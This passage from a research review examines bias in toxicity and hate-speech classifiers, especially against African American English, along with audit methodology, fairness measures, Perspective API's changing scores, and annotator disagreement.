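| Microsoft | 63.9% | 42.0% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 53.4% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 55.0% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 42.3% |

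All five services missed more hate in the two implicit datasets than in Civil Comments. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% on ToxiGen is probably too low. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the service's reported accuracy of 70.3% would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

Google's service missed less hate than most other services, mainly because it flagged so much. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

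Perspective had the opposite problem. It missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts but flagged hardly any harmless ones, which suggests that the threshold was too high for this kind of text. It scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts, but Perspective already flagged 42.3% of the harmless HateXplain posts. It did much better on Civil Comments, a dataset released by its developer, Jigsaw.

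Hartmann and colleagues masked parts of misclassified texts and recorded how the scores changed, to find out which words affected them. Identity words such as "gay" and "jews" often shifted the scores of harmless texts towards hateful, and pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" shifted those of hateful texts towards harmless. The services also performed poorly when a writer replaced the usual name of a group with an unfamiliar or altered term.

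Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors. They attributed 19% to 28% of each service's missed hate to implicit wording. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of the wrongly flagged texts. Reclaimed language accounted for 10% of OpenAI's false positives and 6% of Amazon's, but none of Google's or Perspective's. Perspective may still misread reclaimed slurs, because the researchers put 23% of its false positives in a separate category for slurs and could not always tell who was speaking.

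They also disagreed with some of the original labels, judging 7% to 12% of each service's supposed misses not to be hateful and remaining unsure about another 12% to 18%. The true miss rates may therefore be lower than those in the table, but Perspective would still miss most of the implicit hate in ToxiGen even if a quarter of its errors there were discounted.

The services may have changed since 2024. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked language models to reproduce the same Wikipedia passages and detected changes that the companies had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages about Israel. The tests did not involve slurs, but similar changes can make an audit of a commercial service out of date without anyone outside the company knowing.

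## Could the measured disparities be artefacts?

A classifier that flags AAE twice as often as white-aligned English may be misjudging AAE. The same ratio could also appear if the AAE posts in the sample were more offensive, or if the software that selected them tended to pick posts with swear words. Other measurement problems hide a real disparity.

### Labels that share the classifier's mistakes

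Auditors usually count a classifier's errors by comparing its predictions with annotators' labels. Suppose 1,000 AAE tweets include 100 that are offensive by in-group standards. Annotators mark those 100 and another 200 as offensive, and a classifier learns to copy their labels exactly. Its false positive rate is 0% when measured against the labels, but 22% by in-group standards, because it flags 200 of the 900 tweets that are not offensive.

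The same audit would give a better classifier a worse score. A second classifier that flagged only the 100 tweets that AAE speakers find offensive would appear to miss two thirds of the offensive tweets, so a developer who trusted the audit would keep the first classifier.

Biased labels tend to make over-flagging look less common than it is. Sap and colleagues found more false positives for African American English (AAE) even though they measured them against the original labels. If annotators had marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive, and the classifiers learned to do the same, the actual false positive rates for AAE were higher than the measured ones.

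In-group standards are not always clear, however. The Black annotators in *IYKYK* agreed no more than would be expected by chance about which uses of the n-word were reclaimed. An audit can allow for this by reporting how many in-group annotators objected to each flagged text. A flag is more clearly a mistake when one in ten AAE speakers finds the text offensive than when half do.

Researchers can avoid labels by comparing how often a classifier flags ordinary tweets in each dialect, as both 2019 studies did. But they have to assume something about how offensive those tweets are.

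### Unequal base rates

Sap and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that testing their assumption of equal toxicity would require a deep understanding of the norms around profane and toxic speech. Davidson and colleagues also say that different rates of abuse in the two groups of tweets could explain their results. They had expected more racism in white-aligned tweets, since Black Americans are often its targets, and had no reason to expect a difference in sexism.

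It is possible to estimate how large the difference in abuse would have to be. Suppose that a classifier treats both dialects alike, catching a share *r* of abusive tweets and wrongly flagging a share *f* of harmless ones. If a share *p* of a group's tweets is abusive, the classifier flags

*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*

of them. The Founta classifier called 17.8% of black-aligned and 8.0% of white-aligned tweets abusive, and it caught 88% of the abusive tweets in its own test data. Founta's team estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. If that range holds for white-aligned tweets, between 12% and 15% of black-aligned tweets would have to be abusive to produce the gap.

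That would be at least four times the highest estimate for tweets in general. It isn't impossible, because black-aligned tweets made up only about 2% of the collection and could differ a lot from the average. If abuse is defined to include all swearing, the rate might well reach 12%. But then the disagreement is about whether swearing among friends is abuse, which base rates can't settle.

A false positive rate counts only harmless texts, so it may seem immune to this problem. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why it is not. She was studying COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for either group.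 Both were right, because of an identity that links the two measures:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and *p* is the base rate, here the share of posts that are offensive. PPV is precision, the share of flagged posts that are offensive, and 1 − FNR is recall, the share of offensive posts that the classifier flags.

A classifier can have the same precision and recall in two dialects and still wrongly flag a larger share of harmless posts in the dialect where offensive posts are more common. Suppose precision and recall are both 0.8. If 100 of 1,000 posts in the first dialect are offensive, the classifier catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the 900 harmless posts, or 2.2%. If 200 of 1,000 posts in the second are offensive, it catches 160 and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 harmless posts, or 5%, more than twice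 the rate in the first.

This weakens one of the best-known results from 2019. If precision and recall are equal across groups, the false positive rates differ by the same factor as the odds that a post is offensive. Annotators had called at least seven in eight AAE tweets in the Davidson dataset offensive, which is odds of at least 7 to 1. If they called about 58% of the white-aligned tweets offensive, the difference in odds would account for the entire fivefold gap between the false positive rates, 46.3% for AAE tweets and 9.0% for white-aligned tweets. The share for white-aligned tweets is not reported, but 77% of the whole dataset was offensive, so 58% is plausible.

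The identity doesn't make the gap harmless, because someone who writes an inoffensive AAE tweet is still five times as likely to be flagged. The base rates also depend on search terms and on the labels of annotators who may have misread AAE. Chouldechova raises a similar problem with COMPAS. Researchers know only which offenders the police caught, so an audit can be misleading if the police catch a larger share of one group's offenders.

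### Dialect inferred from words and neighbourhoods

In 2016, Su Lin Blodgett and two colleagues built the dialect classifier that both 2019 studies used. They matched geotagged tweets with census data on the racial make-up of the surrounding area, then found which words were typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. The model estimates how much of a tweet's language is associated with each of the four groups. Sap and colleagues counted a tweet as AAE if the model gave that dialect a probability above 80%. Davidson and colleagues averaged the estimates over all of a user's tweets and required at least 80% Black-associated language and no more than 10% Hispanic- and Asian-associated language combined.

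The AAE probability estimates dialect, not race. Among Twitter users who had reported their race in a survey, its correlation with being African American was only 0.21. The correlation is low partly because only 9% of the survey's participants were African American. Still, it means that a classifier's treatment of "AAE tweets" is not a direct measure of its treatment of Black users.

If the dialect model made random mistakes, they would make the disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose that a quarter of the tweets it labels as AAE are really in other kinds of English. If an abuse classifier flags 22% of all the tweets labelled as AAE, but only 8% of those in other kinds of English, then it flags about 27% of the genuine AAE tweets.

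But the dialect model's mistakes may not be random. Davidson and colleagues concede that it may identify Black-associated language by some of the same words that the abuse classifiers use to identify abuse. A dialect model that relies on the n-word, for example, will select the AAE tweets most likely to be flagged and miss the rest.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the disparities are not merely artefacts. Most of the gap would remain without the tweets containing the n-word form or "bitch". The survey of Twitter users doesn't rely on the dialect model, and African American users' tweets still scored about one and a half times as high as White users' tweets. That smaller ratio is the better estimate of how the classifiers treated Black Twitter users, though it still assumes that the two groups' tweets were equally offensive.

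### Swearing, topic and matched pairs

Researchers need to control for swearing to find out whether classifiers react to AAE grammar or spelling. But they should not control for it when measuring whether AAE speakers have more harmless posts flagged, because controlling for words such as "ass" would remove some of the errors they are looking for.

Davidson and colleagues' keyword test compares tweets that share a word, but people may use that word differently. The researchers expected the form of the n-word they tested to be more hostile in white-aligned tweets, so a good classifier would flag those tweets more often. Equal flag rates could therefore mean that the classifier is too strict with black-aligned tweets, too lenient with white-aligned ones, or both. Two tweets with the same keyword can also differ in topic.

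Matched pairs avoid much of this by comparing two versions of the same sentence. If the versions mean the same thing, neither base rates nor topic can explain a difference in their scores. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) scored such pairs with Perspective and two versions of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. In one pair, the standard version is "All my friends on the porch and never in the house", and the AAE version respells some words and replaces "friends" with a form of the n-word. Another pair is "I can't forget you" and "Cant fuhgit you".

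| System | Porch sentence, standard | Porch sentence, AAE | "I can't forget you" | "Cant fuhgit you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Detoxify | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Detoxify Unbiased | 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

The second pair is more interesting because it contains no slur or swear word. Detoxify may have classified "fuhgit" as a disguised obscenity, which would still be an error. Even the version designed to reduce bias gave it a score of 0.53.

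Such pairs prove that the errors exist but not how common they are. Resende and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, and few people may ever write "fuhgit". The three systems are also not independent, since Detoxify was trained on comments that Jigsaw had released. VADER, a sentiment program that uses a word list, gave all the sentences a neutral score of zero, but this may be because none of the words were on its list rather than because it is fair.

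Resende and colleagues analysed tweets, captions from YouTube film reviews and two collections of spoken interviews. They counted expressions from *Black Talk*, Geneva Smitherman's dictionary of African American language, and controlled for parts of speech and types of vocabulary. They also used a language model to find sentences with similar meanings. In most settings, texts with more African American English expressions received worse scores, even when their meanings were similar.

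The association was weaker in the interviews than online. Unusual spelling may explain some of the difference, and people may also swear less in an interview. The controls are also limited, because two sentences about the same film can be close in meaning even when only one is rude.

Ideally, AAE speakers would write or approve both versions of each matched pair. Researchers could then check that the versions are equally polite and similar in meaning.

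### Thresholds and measures of fairness

The choice of threshold can determine whether a disparity appears. At 0.5, Perspective would flag the AAE porch sentence but not the standard one. At 0.8, the default in Coral's comment software, neither Perspective nor either version of Detoxify would flag either sentence. An auditor who tested only that threshold would find no disparity in these pairs, even though their scores differ by up to 0.73.

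Sap and colleagues compared ordinary tweets by averaging the classifiers' probabilities, which avoids choosing a threshold, but an average doesn't show how many tweets a site would remove. The gap could come from many AAE tweets scoring slightly higher or from a few scoring much higher. Publishing flag rates at a range of thresholds would distinguish these cases.

Auditors also have to decide what should be equal. Chouldechova describes four common measures, which translate to offensive-language detection as follows.

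| Measure | What is equal in both dialects |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of posts flagged |
| Error rate balance | The false positive rate and the false negative rate |
| Predictive parity | The share of flagged posts that are offensive |
| Calibration | The chance that a post with a given score is offensive |

Davidson and colleagues mainly tested for statistical parity. Sap and colleagues tested false positive rates on labelled tweets, then compared average scores on unlabelled ones. A classifier could fail one of these tests and pass another without either study being wrong.

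For someone whose harmless posts keep disappearing, the false positive rate is the most relevant measure. But equalising it across dialects can mean missing more offensive posts when base rates differ. In the example with 10% and 20% offensive posts, suppose a developer lowers the second dialect's false positive rate from 5% to 2.2% and keeps precision at 0.8. By Chouldechova's identity, recall in that dialect would have to fall from 80% to 36%.

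The people left unprotected may speak the same dialect. Harris and colleagues point out that some hate in AAE targets Black people who also belong to another marginalised group. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better to let precision differ between groups, for instance by setting a different threshold for each. A moderation site that did so would first have to guess each writer's dialect, and some of those guesses would be wrong.

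### How much does a high accuracy score prove?

The best toxicity models score very well on standard tests. One common measure is ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that such results are inflated because the tests keep only the majority label, so a model's verdict can count as entirely correct even when four in ten annotators reject it.

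The disagreement deconvolution is meant to measure how many people would agree with a model, without penalising the model for annotators' slips. It estimates each annotator's primary label, which is the label that person would choose most often if asked about the same comment repeatedly.

It starts with how often annotators contradict themselves. Jigsaw's dataset of 1.8 million comments includes 100,696 repeated annotations. If an annotator departs from the primary label with probability *p*, two answers to the same question differ when exactly one of them is a departure:

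*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues calculated this separately for comments with different levels of agreement. For comments that between 55% and 60% of annotators had labelled "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* was about 0.18.

The next step removes the estimated slips. Suppose that six of ten annotators call a comment toxic. If *t* is the share whose primary label is "toxic", then

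0.6 = *t*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *t*)*p*

which makes *t* about 65%. The majority grows because random slips push the votes towards an even split. Gordon and colleagues' own worked example gives 54% toxic, 28% harmless and 18% that are not primary labels, which is nearly the same split once the 18% are left out.

Finally, they draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares and test the model against all ten. Even a correct prediction for this comment would match only six or seven of the ten labels.

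The effect was large. A model built with a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition had an ROC AUC of 0.973 on the usual test but 0.726 on the new one. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer scored 0.734 on the new test. Its recall was only 0.494, so about half of all "toxic" judgements came from people whom the majority had outvoted. The same kind of classifier kept an accuracy of 99.7% on a task about the meanings of words.

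The ROC AUC of 0.734 that Gordon and colleagues describe as the highest any classifier could achieve is a limit only for classifiers that output only yes or no. A model that outputs a probability can score higher by ranking a comment that 40% of people find toxic above one that nobody finds toxic.

The correction is also approximate. Estimating annotators' slips with another method raised the limit from 0.734 to 0.806. The main method was tested on 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times, so that their usual answers were known. It brought the measured accuracy 27% closer to the figure based on those answers, and ROC AUC 36% closer, but most of the error remained.

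Overall accuracy is an unreliable way to compare how a classifier treats different dialects. The Davidson classifier in Sap and colleagues' study was *more* accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), largely because it agreed with annotators who had called nearly all the AAE tweets offensive. The deconvolution would show how many annotators disagreed, but not whether they spoke AAE. If AAE speakers made up 3% of the annotators, their views would get only 3% of the weight in the corrected score, so auditors would need to run the calculation separately for AAE speakers.

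### A measuring instrument that kept changing

Many measurements of toxicity depend on Perspective, which Jigsaw has retrained several times. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) tested how much this retraining affects scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored the prompts with Perspective by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023.

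The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a 49% reduction, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts were no longer rated toxic, and only 232 were newly rated toxic.

Updates to Perspective also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark run by Stanford researchers, had tested 37 models with Perspective at different times. When HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' old answers. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and there were 24 changes in the ranking, with one OpenAI model moving from 35th to 23rd. Jigsaw announced some updates but had told users it couldn't notify them of every one.

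A comparison between AAE and standard English remains valid after retraining if researchers scored both at the same time, but the results are hard to apply to later versions. Perspective's 95% score for "I saw his ass yesterday" comes from the version that Sap and colleagues used, and a later version may have scored the sentence higher or lower. Researchers also cannot infer from a fall in scores that Perspective became fairer, because the disparity would have grown if scores for standard English fell faster.

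*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. It describes a circular process in which researchers used Perspective's scores to label datasets, trained or steered language models with those labels, and then used Perspective to measure how toxic the models were. If Perspective wrongly rated AAE as toxic, a model that avoided AAE would get a better score.

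Researchers could show that Perspective gave AAE higher scores, but they could not tell whether the cause was the choice of annotators, their instructions or the comments. Jigsaw published a good deal about the system, including some tests for bias, but did not document who the annotators were or what instructions they had received. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. It attracted more criticism partly because it was easier to study.

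Jigsaw is closing Perspective API, and after 31 December 2026 nobody outside Google will be able to test it on new sentences. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which researchers can still reanalyse. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines, which would let researchers investigate the causes of the disparities.

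Replacing Perspective with another commercial service could repeat the problem. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, offers a model under a name that always points to the latest version. Downloaded models don't change unless someone changes them. However, a guard model's classifications also depend on the policy in its prompt, so researchers would need to save that too.

### What would a convincing audit contain?

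A convincing audit would use ordinary posts by people who had reported their own race and whether they spoke AAE, rather than posts found by searching for slurs or using a dialect model. Several AAE speakers and several other people would judge each post, with enough context to understand it. The auditors would ask some annotators the same question twice and publish every label, so that readers could tell slips from lasting disagreement.

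The auditors could then calculate the base rate, precision and both error rates for each dialect, once using the AAE speakers' judgements and once using the other annotators'. Reporting the results at several thresholds would show whether a disparity depended on one threshold. Matched pairs written by AAE speakers would help identify which words or constructions caused the errors. The auditors would also need to record the date, the model version and any policy they gave the model, and to rescore a fixed set of texts whenever the system changed.

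The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10%, auditors would need about 435 harmless posts in each dialect, preferably all by different people, which is feasible. But if only 3% of posts are offensive, auditors would have to check about 14,500 posts per dialect to find 435 offensive ones for comparing false negatives. They could check fewer by sampling more heavily from posts that a classifier scores as likely to be offensive, then weighting the results to match the original stream.

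None of the dialect studies from 2019 to 2025 did all of this. Sap and colleagues came closest on race, but nobody had labelled their survey participants' tweets for offensiveness. A panel of AAE speakers could settle much of the argument by judging a random sample of such tweets. Base rates could explain the gap in the scores if the panel found the African American users' tweets offensive one and a half times as often as the other group's, but if it found little difference, the gap would come from the classifiers.

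## Is annotator disagreement a minority view or noise?

A two-to-one vote does not show whether the outvoted annotator understood something the others missed, was unsure, or clicked the wrong button. Majority voting works as intended if most dissent is error, but it discards real opinions if most dissent is sincere. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. The paper assumes that annotators usually give their best judgement, which is part of what researchers dispute.

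### Beliefs and identity

Some of the best evidence for real differences of opinion comes from Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 American crowdworkers how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five contained swearing. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs, including one on racism that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards racial minorities.

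The table shows how strongly some characteristics correlated with the ratings. A dash means the study found no significant correlation, and 0.08 fell just short of significance.

| Participant's characteristic | Rated anti-Black posts offensive | Rated AAE posts racist | Rated swearing offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
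| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |

A correlation of −0.51 means that scores for racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation in how offensive participants found the anti-Black posts (0.51² = 0.26). Careless clicking can't produce a correlation that strong. However, the questionnaire and the posts cover some of the same attitudes. In one post, the writer asks why there is no white history month, and someone who shares that resentment is unlikely to call the post offensive.

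Participants' race mattered less than their beliefs. On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 and White participants rated it 3.59, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random Black participant would give a higher rating than a random White participant about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

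The paper's summary also links racist beliefs to rating AAE as more toxic, but the evidence is weak. The correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and it is with rating AAE posts as racist, not as offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which combined AAE with swearing or slurs. The link between racist beliefs and rating AAE as offensive again fell just short of significance. But conservative participants rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, especially those containing the n-word form ending in "-a".

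Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE in either study. This counts against the theory that classifiers over-flag AAE because most annotators are White, but does not refute it. The first study had only about 83 Black participants, too few to rule out a gap as large as the one for anti-Black posts. Its AAE posts were also mild, and some of the Black participants may not have spoken AAE.

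*Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues) found no correlation between annotators' attitudes and their sexism labels, though annotators' ethnicity seemed related to the labels. This was a pilot study, so it may have missed a weak effect.

### Countries and regions

Nationality also affects how people label posts, but less than the headline figures suggest. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduces CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. Five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority vote in each country decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts.

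Two panels of five people will sometimes disagree, even if they come from the same country. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 annotators. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, while pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average. Grouping annotators by country therefore raised disagreement by only about two percentage points, from about 19% to 21% of posts.

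Some pairs of countries differed more. Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0% of posts. However, the researchers recruited Singaporeans and South Africans through different websites, so differences between the sites' users may explain part of the disagreement.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) reports how 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, rated 4,554 comments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement within a region ranged from 0.09 to 0.14. North Americans agreed more with one another (0.14) than with people elsewhere (0.11), so region mattered, but agreement among North Americans was still very low. Agreement was bound to be low, since the researchers chose half the comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

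They also sorted participants into six clusters by moral values, such as respect for authority or concern for equality. Agreement within the clusters ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. Participants in one cluster agreed with each other more than participants from the same region did, while those in another agreed less.

### From group averages to individuals

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men find a remark offensive. Someone who guesses "offensive" for every woman and "harmless" for every man will be correct for 120 of the 200 people, or 60%, compared with about 50% for someone who tosses a coin. Although the groups differ by 20 points, knowing a person's gender helps only a little in predicting whether they find the remark offensive.

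A characteristic that barely helps to predict individual judgments can still have a large effect on majority labels. If 25 women drawn at random from a large population with these rates voted on the remark, a majority would call it offensive 85% of the time, compared with 15% for 25 men.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how well demographics predict individuals' ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues' dataset, made by 5,002 people. Their basic model had a separate output for each person. A second version added a layer for the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third replaced these groups with random ones. For women's ratings, the average F1 score was 0.62 in all three versions. For every characteristic, the model with real groups did not predict ratings significantly better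 than the one with random groups.

The basic model had already learned from about 17 ratings by each person, so the study shows only that demographics add little to a record of someone's past judgements. They might help more with a person whose ratings the model has not seen. Orlikowski and colleagues also left out race, and they would expect larger benefits if the comments were about the demographic groups being modelled. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested fine-tuned large language models using race as well as gender, age and education. Demographics again brought no significant improvement, but training on individuals' own ratings helped considerably.

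These results are evidence against treating an annotator's ratings as the view of a group. They are also evidence against dismissing disagreement as noise, because past ratings could not predict later ones if people answered at random. The models may partly have learned just that some people are stricter than others.

Members of the same group also disagree with each other, as the low agreement in *IYKYK* illustrates. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) measured polarisation, meaning how far ratings split into separate peaks, in four datasets. They compared polarisation within each group with that of random groups of the same size and found significant differences by race or gender in every dataset. The direction of these differences is harder to interpret, because the paper treats a positive score as a sign that a group disagrees with everyone else, but its formula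 gives one when the group is more divided than a random group. Black annotators scored 0.21 in one dataset and −0.04 in another.

### How much of it is noise?

Some annotators are careless. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They removed 19 annotators, or 15%, for low-quality work such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating.

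The other 104 still disagreed often. Their majority verdict differed from an expert's on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these cases only the expert saw a danger. The experts may have known more, or they may have applied stricter standards, since their job included writing the guidelines for such ratings. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing sincere differences from errors needs more work.

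Annotators who misunderstand a comment can also appear to hold a different opinion of it. The comments in D3CODE were all in English, which every participant claimed to read well, and participants could say when they did not understand one. North Americans did so for about 6% of comments, and people in sub-Saharan Africa for about 2%. Perhaps some people outside North America guessed instead of admitting confusion, which would make the cultural differences look larger than they are.

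Removing every annotator who often disagrees with the majority would be a poor solution. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that standard methods of estimating annotators' competence treat the consensus as correct, and so risk discarding a minority's valid judgements. Timing checks avoid that problem because they do not depend on other annotators' answers.

Asking the same person twice is another way to tell a minority view from noise without assuming the majority is right. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) compares this to asking people their favourite ice cream flavour. Their answers will differ, but each person should answer consistently.

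Annotators do not always give the same answer twice. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 people judged whether 96 texts were hateful, then did so again at least two weeks later. On average, people gave the same answer both times in 74.5% of cases, while two different people agreed in 64.2%.

The idea behind the disagreement deconvolution, that people sometimes slip from a settled view at random, allows a rough estimate of how often they really hold different opinions. If everyone slips equally often, two people with the same settled view will disagree 25.5% of the time, just as one person does between sessions. If *d* is the share of texts on which two people's settled views differ, they will disagree on

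0.255(1 − *d*) + 0.745*d* = 0.358

of all texts, which makes *d* about 21%. So two people disagreed on more than a third of the texts but had different settled views on only about a fifth. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, ran a similar test with 16 people and 50 texts that had divided earlier annotators. People agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time and with each other 68.3%, which puts *d* at about one in eight.

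Both studies are small, and the calculation treats a change of mind as an error, although the person may have thought carefully about a borderline joke both times. Still, the results support both explanations, since much of the disagreement would disappear in a second session but some would remain. In the first study, 88.4% of majority votes stayed the same between sessions, which is a good reason to use them.

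### Telling opinion from error

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues proposed that self-agreement can also help to classify individual texts. Under their proposal, a text probably divides opinion if people disagree with one another but stick to their own answers, and it is probably ambiguous or poorly annotated if they also contradict themselves. Two researchers tested this by labelling the texts subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their labels had no significant relationship to the agreement scores. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other about the offensive-language texts (kappa = 0.26), so the test may have failed because their labels were unreliable.

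Larger panels help show how people are split. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that estimates of polarisation improved little beyond 20 annotators per text, which is still far more than the usual three to five. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite research on whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as more ratings came in. Persistence alone does not prove that people hold different opinions, because a large panel of unsure people could also keep splitting 70 to 30. Asking the whole panel again would settle the matter, because the 30% would be the same people both times if the split reflected opinion, and different people if it reflected uncertainty.

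The reasons annotators give can show why they disagree. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), which also concerns inferences between sentences, annotators who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label. Muhumuza and colleagues found that HateXplain annotators who chose different labels mostly highlighted overlapping words, which makes inattention a less likely explanation for their disagreement.

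For CREHate, two researchers studied 400 posts on which annotators from different countries disagreed. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as strong views on a divisive topic. Two people who disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic may have the same values. The researchers inferred these reasons from the posts, without asking the annotators.

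### Should every minority view count?

A dissenting view can be sincere and consistent but still harmful. Annotators who score high on measures of racist beliefs may well rate an anti-Black post as harmless every time they see it. A model that learns to give their judgement more weight will protect Black users less, even if they are a minority of annotators.

Perspective may have had this problem. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings given by people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by people low in them (0.17). Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues call this analysis a pilot, and the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.056).

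To exclude annotators with racist beliefs, developers would need a test for such beliefs, and many people would regard a questionnaire about racial inequality as a political test. Fleisig and colleagues would instead give more weight to the group that a text targets. Davani and colleagues are more cautious. They do not want their data used to support treating any cultural group's labels as more correct, and they say that if a group is more likely to find content offensive, that does not necessarily justify a different moderation policy for that group.

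Knowledge of a dialect is a better reason to give an annotator's label extra weight than identity alone. An AAE speaker who explains that "his ass" can mean "him" is describing a rule of grammar, which linguists and other speakers can check. Someone who finds the phrase vulgar is reporting a reaction, which may be equally sincere but does not show what the writer meant. Developers rarely know what each annotator understands, so they may have to use group membership as a rough guide.

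### One rule or many opinions

Whether disagreement is a minority view or noise depends largely on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which records what annotators believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one stated rule. Disagreement in a descriptive dataset is information about annotators' beliefs, while in a prescriptive one it means someone misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear. Most datasets follow neither approach properly, so users cannot tell which kind of disagreement they contain.

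The researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 tweets.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but a short definition did not help. Even if all the disagreement that remained with detailed guidelines came from random slips, each annotator would have slipped only about 3% of the time. Carelessness was therefore a minor cause of disagreement in the other groups, unless the guidelines also made people much more attentive.

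A site has good reasons to prefer a single rule. The rule treats identical posts alike, whichever annotators judge them, and if published, it tells people in advance what they may write. Röttger and colleagues add that people can challenge a belief once it is written down. The public can do this only if the site publishes its rule. Facebook's moderators, for example, used 300 pages of guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

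Someone still has to write the rule that annotators follow, and high agreement does not make it fair. Twenty annotators who follow a rule that "ass" is always obscene will all agree about "I saw his ass yesterday", and they will all misjudge it, because "his ass" here means "him". Applying the rule to everyone would remove more harmless posts by people who use the word this way. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief can disregard non-majority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in the choice. They also recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work, because no guidelines cover every case.

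*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text. If AAE speakers then objected to many of the labels based on one guideline, the people who wrote that guideline would know to rewrite it.

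## Does preference training push language models towards the majority view?

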